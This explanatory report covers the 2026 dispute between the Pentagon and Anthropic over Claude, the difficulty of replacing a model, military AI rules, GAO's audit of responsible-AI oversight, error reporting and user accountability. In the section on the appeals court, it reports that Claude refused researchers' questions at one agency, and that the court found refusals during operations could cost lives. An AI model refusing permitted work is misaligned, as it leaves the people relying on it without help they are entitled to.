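The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that officials said it was unworkable to argue over individual uses with a supplier. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using Anthropic's products after a six-month phase-out.

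Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August, a court in California ruled for Anthropic under one law and found that the government had retaliated against it for speaking publicly. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

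The Washington court considered evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Although Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, the court found that the Pentagon reasonably feared people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

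Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 18 November the government asked the full appeals court not to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing.

#### A new model has new faults

Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that staff did not want to switch from Claude, which they considered better than the alternatives. Some delayed giving it up, and others prepared to return to it once the dispute ended. The Pentagon's AI chief said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start replacing the tools in use for the Iran war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

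Users quoted in Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) gave a much longer estimate for the full replacement. People who want to keep a tool have a reason to overestimate how hard it is to replace, but the Pentagon's deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activities was 30 September, less than seven months after the designation.

A replacement can be just as accurate and still catch users out. Suppose a unit puts the same 100 questions to both models:

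| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 80 | 8 |
| **Old model wrong** | 9 | 3 |

Of 100 questions, the old model gets 88 right and the new one 89, but 8 of the new model's 11 errors are on questions the old one answered correctly. A buyer who compares only the totals might miss this and consider the models interchangeable. A user who has learned where the old model goes wrong may not check those 8 answers. The unit should therefore read the 8 cases, look for a pattern and show it to users before the switch. It should also retest every shared agent, since instructions written for one model may work badly with another.

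The choice of testers for a replacement model also matters. Tax Heal's *Pentagon Tests OpenAI and Google Models to Replace Anthropic’s Claude* describes a trial in which 25 "super users" from five commands gave OpenAI and Google models the same requests and compared the results. The website is a weak source for military news, so its account needs confirmation. If the account is right, the trial could show which model experts prefer, but not which errors a clerk would miss.

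The dispute also affects how a unit should prepare for refusals. A refusal is easier to notice than a false answer, but it can still leave a planner without help at a bad moment. Suppliers should list the requests their tools are likely to refuse, and the unit should keep another way to do the work.

Fortune reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said its leaders were shocked by how dependent they might be on one supplier. On 1 May, the Pentagon raised the number of companies approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Having more suppliers makes it easier to replace a tool, but staff can't learn the weaknesses of eight models. A unit could choose one main tool and one spare, and test its staff on both.

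### Rules that cover the office as well as the weapon

Military rules on AI often deal with weapons more strictly than with the software that helps people decide what to attack.

| Document | What it covers | What it requires for users |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Realistic tests, and controls that trained operators can readily understand |
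| US AI strategy, January 2026 | AI across the Pentagon | Rapid adoption, with measures of the effect on missions |
| Britain's JSP 936, 2024 | AI across British defence | Senior officers responsible for AI, and assessments of ethical risk |
| NATO's revised AI strategy, 2024 | AI in the alliance | Accountability, traceability and shared arrangements for testing |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Military AI, including decision support and office systems | Training for those who use AI or approve its use |

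Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers a weapon whose own software finds and ranks targets for an operator, but not systems that aren't weapons. If Maven ranks a list of buildings, an officer picks one and a separate missile destroys it, the directive probably doesn't apply to Maven. It is even less likely to apply to a chatbot that drafts the intelligence report behind the strike.

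The January 2026 strategy covers these tools but mainly aims to speed up adoption. It requires the Pentagon to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release, according to Kane and Chaudhry. It also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive rules on testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute requires them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* adds that the strategy calls for models without supplier usage limits that might restrict lawful military applications.

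Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, but are concerned that the Pentagon hasn't built enough testing capacity to replace them. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made reliable and controllable AI one of its four aims, but assigned no office or funding to achieve it. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that rushed testing can defeat its own purpose, because users will bypass a model they have learned not to trust.

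Thirty days is enough for some useful tests. An office that handles 2,000 summaries a month could run the test with 70 seeded errors in that time if it had prepared the cases before the model arrived. It could not find out whether people still check carefully after three months. The deadline is workable for low-risk tasks in an organisation that has staff ready to test, but it is a poor reason to let an untested model help choose targets.

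Britain's JSP 936 comes closer to covering everyday tools, because it applies to AI across defence and makes named senior people responsible for it. Ministry of Defence officials have to follow it because it is an internal directive. NATO's strategy sets out principles that each member has to put into practice.

The training clause of the Political Declaration is the most relevant to non-specialist users. Signatories agree that people who use military AI, or approve its use, should understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make sound judgments in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. But the Declaration isn't legally binding and sets no test of that understanding. A ministry could make the clause measurable by publishing the share of users and approvers who have passed a test with deliberately planted errors.

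### What GAO found at the Pentagon

Rules also need people to carry them out. On 14 October 2026, GAO, the audit office of Congress, published its findings on how the Pentagon manages "responsible AI", its programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, writes the guidance, and the services and agencies have to find their own staff to apply it.

The CDAO division for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was restructuring. The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI that month, or 126 for each person in the division, which would leave less than two working days a year for each use even if they did no other work. The services are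 supposed to do most of the checking, but they rely on the division for guidance.

In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. The council at which the services discuss common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had prevented it from meeting. Officials from four organisations told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during the gap.

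GAO also surveyed ten military organisations about one AI project each. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the requirements for four projects did not match the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI. For three, officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said a memo does not have the force of a departmental instruction.

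These ten projects can't represent all 378. GAO did not measure how many mistakes users made, and its evidence is much stronger on staffing than on harm. Owen Daniels of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that the staffing shortage could make it harder to teach the force about AI. That is plausible, since the Marine Corps told GAO it lacked responsible-AI tools on classified systems, where a mistake could cause serious harm.

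GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a written charter and address the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed, but had done neither by 22 October. In January, Hegseth had argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment". That may be a reason to test faster, but three people would still have to keep up with a rapidly growing number of tools.

The shortage of staff extends beyond this division. GAO has also asked the Pentagon to set a timeline for fully identifying its AI workforce. According to GAO, the Pentagon planned in 2024 to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money. A unit that needs help will struggle to find an AI specialist until its ministry knows where those specialists work.

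#### A small audit anyone can repeat

An internal auditor could pick 20 of the 378 uses at random and ask each team four questions:

1. Who is responsible for the tool?
2. When did anyone last test it with ordinary users?
3. What has changed since?
4. How many errors have users reported?

Suppose 5 of the 20 teams have never tested their tool with users. The Wilson interval then runs from about 11% to 47%, so the ministry can expect roughly 40 to 180 untested tools overall. Even the lower end would justify action. The auditor should also ask to see the test results, because a team may count a demonstration as a test.

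The ministry should then share what it learns. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) calls on agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. If one base discovers that a supplier's logs leave out the model version, the next base's contract should require logs to include it.

### What commanders owe their staff

Commanders have to keep the workload low enough that their staff have time to do their checks. A commander who can't do that should state in writing which checks staff may skip, so that responsibility for the risk falls on the commander.

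The commander also has to protect people who refuse an output, including those who turn out to be wrong. Suppose a clerk thinks there is a 20% chance that a bridge limit is false, and that a false limit would bring down the bridge. Calling an engineer delays the convoy by an hour, which the commander considers a fiftieth as bad as a collapse. The call is worth making whenever the chance of a collapse is above 2%, so she should clearly hold the order. But four times out of five the limit will be correct and the delay unnecessary, and if she is reprimanded each time, she will soon stop calling.

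A local order can give some protection to a user who refuses to act on a tool's output. It can bar supervisors from counting an honest refusal against her in a performance report, require anyone who overrules her to sign for the decision, and let her take a serious objection to a lawyer or inspector outside her chain of command. If a user refuses nearly every output, the commander can still test that user on a mix of correct and incorrect ones.

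### A form for errors and near misses

A near miss, such as the false report about the Chinese ship, is an error that someone catches before it does harm. Near misses are useful because they reveal the same weaknesses as accidents, and more people are willing to talk about a near miss than an accident.

US Marine Corps users of GenAI.mil have no obvious place to report wrong answers. The Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) provides a help desk for technical problems and a mailbox for general feedback, both at the same email address. It sets out no procedure for dealing with a wrong answer that a user has already passed on.

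A usable form takes about two minutes. A button beside the tool's answer can open it and attach the request, the output, its sources and the model version, so the user has only five questions left:

| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| What were you doing? | Planning a fuel convoy |
| What was wrong? | The tool gave a limit of 50 tonnes. The new survey says 30. |
| How did you find out? | I looked in the engineers' register. |
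| How far did the error get? | Into the draft order, which nobody had signed |
| Who else might have it? | Two units that use the same folder |

The reporting form should not include a question about who was to blame. People should be able to submit it even if they aren't sure the tool's answer was wrong, because an engineer can determine that later.

The person who runs the tool in the unit should see the report the same day and warn anyone else who may have the same error. The service's AI office should get every report without the user's name, and the supplier should get a version with military secrets removed. If the error came from a classified system, the report has to stay on that system's network, so the supplier needs engineers with security clearance. The user should get a reply, since people tend to stop reporting when nothing seems to happen.

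Fault reports need to go beyond the unit to a central team, because some faults are too rare for one office to recognise. A fault that affects one summary in 5,000 would appear about once every two and a half months in an office that handles 2,000 summaries a month. Across 100 such offices it would appear about 40 times a month, and the central team could find the pattern.

American aviation has long had a confidential reporting system. NASA collects reports from pilots and air traffic controllers and removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A military scheme could likewise protect a clerk who believed a citation made up by a chatbot, but not an officer who used a chatbot to write up an inspection that never happened.

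The number of reports is a poor measure of how safe a tool is. If clerks catch 68 of the 80 wrong summaries their office gets in a month but file only ten reports, they are reporting about 15% of the errors they catch. If the number of reports then fell to five, the tool might have improved or some clerks might have given up reporting. The commander can find out which by having an engineer check a random sample of summaries. Giving staff a prize for few errors will probably discourage them from reporting.

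### Should the user be accountable for everything?

The same Marine Corps order makes all personnel responsible for verifying GenAI.mil's output before official use and holds the user "accountable for any products derived from the system".

There is a good case for this rule. Without it, a staff officer could blame the software for a report he never read. The user is often the only person who has seen both the tool's answer and the documents behind it. Accountability can also improve checking. In an experiment published in 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they had to answer for other things, such as speed. A commander who praises only fast work may therefore lose this benefit.

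The main objection is that the rule burdens the person who knows least about the system. A corporal can't see the training data and may not know that the model changed overnight. If an Air Force office can't get enough information from its suppliers, he can't either. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a system fails, although he had little control over it. A Marine who expects punishment for any wrong product also has a reason not to report one he has already sent.

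Users are responsible for some errors but not others, so it helps to ask of each error whether a competent user could have caught it. An investigator can test this by giving ten trained colleagues the same output, documents and time limit, with the faulty output mixed in among sound ones so that they don't expect an error. If eight of them catch it, the user probably should have too. If only two do, the tool, the data or the workload is more likely to be the cause. Ten people give only a rough answer, so a five-to-five split is inconclusive.

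| What happened | Who should answer for it first |
|---|---|
| A clerk had time to open a cited regulation but didn't | The clerk |
| A clerk compared the answer with the official database, which was wrong | The owner of the database |
| A supplier changed the model without the promised notice, and it began to misread tables | The supplier |
| A ministry bought the tool without any right to such notice | The ministry |
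| An officer had 45 seconds to check each target | The commander who set the pace |

More than one party can be responsible for the same error. A clerk who skips an easy check is at fault even if the database was also wrong.

The rule would be fairer if it made users accountable for the checks a trained person could make with the time and sources provided, and made those who provide the time, sources and tools accountable for what they provide. A commander could put this in a local order without waiting for the Marine Corps to change its own order. The local order should also define "accountable", which in the original wording could mean explaining a mistake, correcting it or facing punishment.

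### What the law of war requires

The law of war places duties on the people who plan or decide on attacks. The main written rules are in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise harm to civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military.

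The United States has not joined this treaty but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. If there is doubt about whether a school is in military use, the treaty requires an attacker to presume that it is not. The Pentagon's law of war manual, as revised in 2023, similarly tells commanders to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so an honest error is not automatically a violation. Courts and investigators consider what the person knew, or could reasonably have found out, at the time. But approval by software doesn't meet the duty. An officer who approves a strike on a building because it ranks high on Maven's list still needs a reason to believe it is a military target.

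AI tools can also raise the standard for what counts as feasible. If software can find a recent image of a site in one minute, it becomes harder to argue that looking at one wasn't feasible. A hurried decision is easier to justify when missiles are incoming than when the attacker chose the timetable. A commander who wants to show that his staff did what was feasible should keep a record of the images and reports they consulted, the dates of those sources and any doubts raised.

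Lawyers disagree about how far down the chain of command these duties reach. An analyst who only supplies a fact may not count as planning an attack, while an officer who selects the target clearly does. Criminal liability usually requires more than carelessness, which is why UN investigators called the Minab strike reckless. Commanders can also be liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act.
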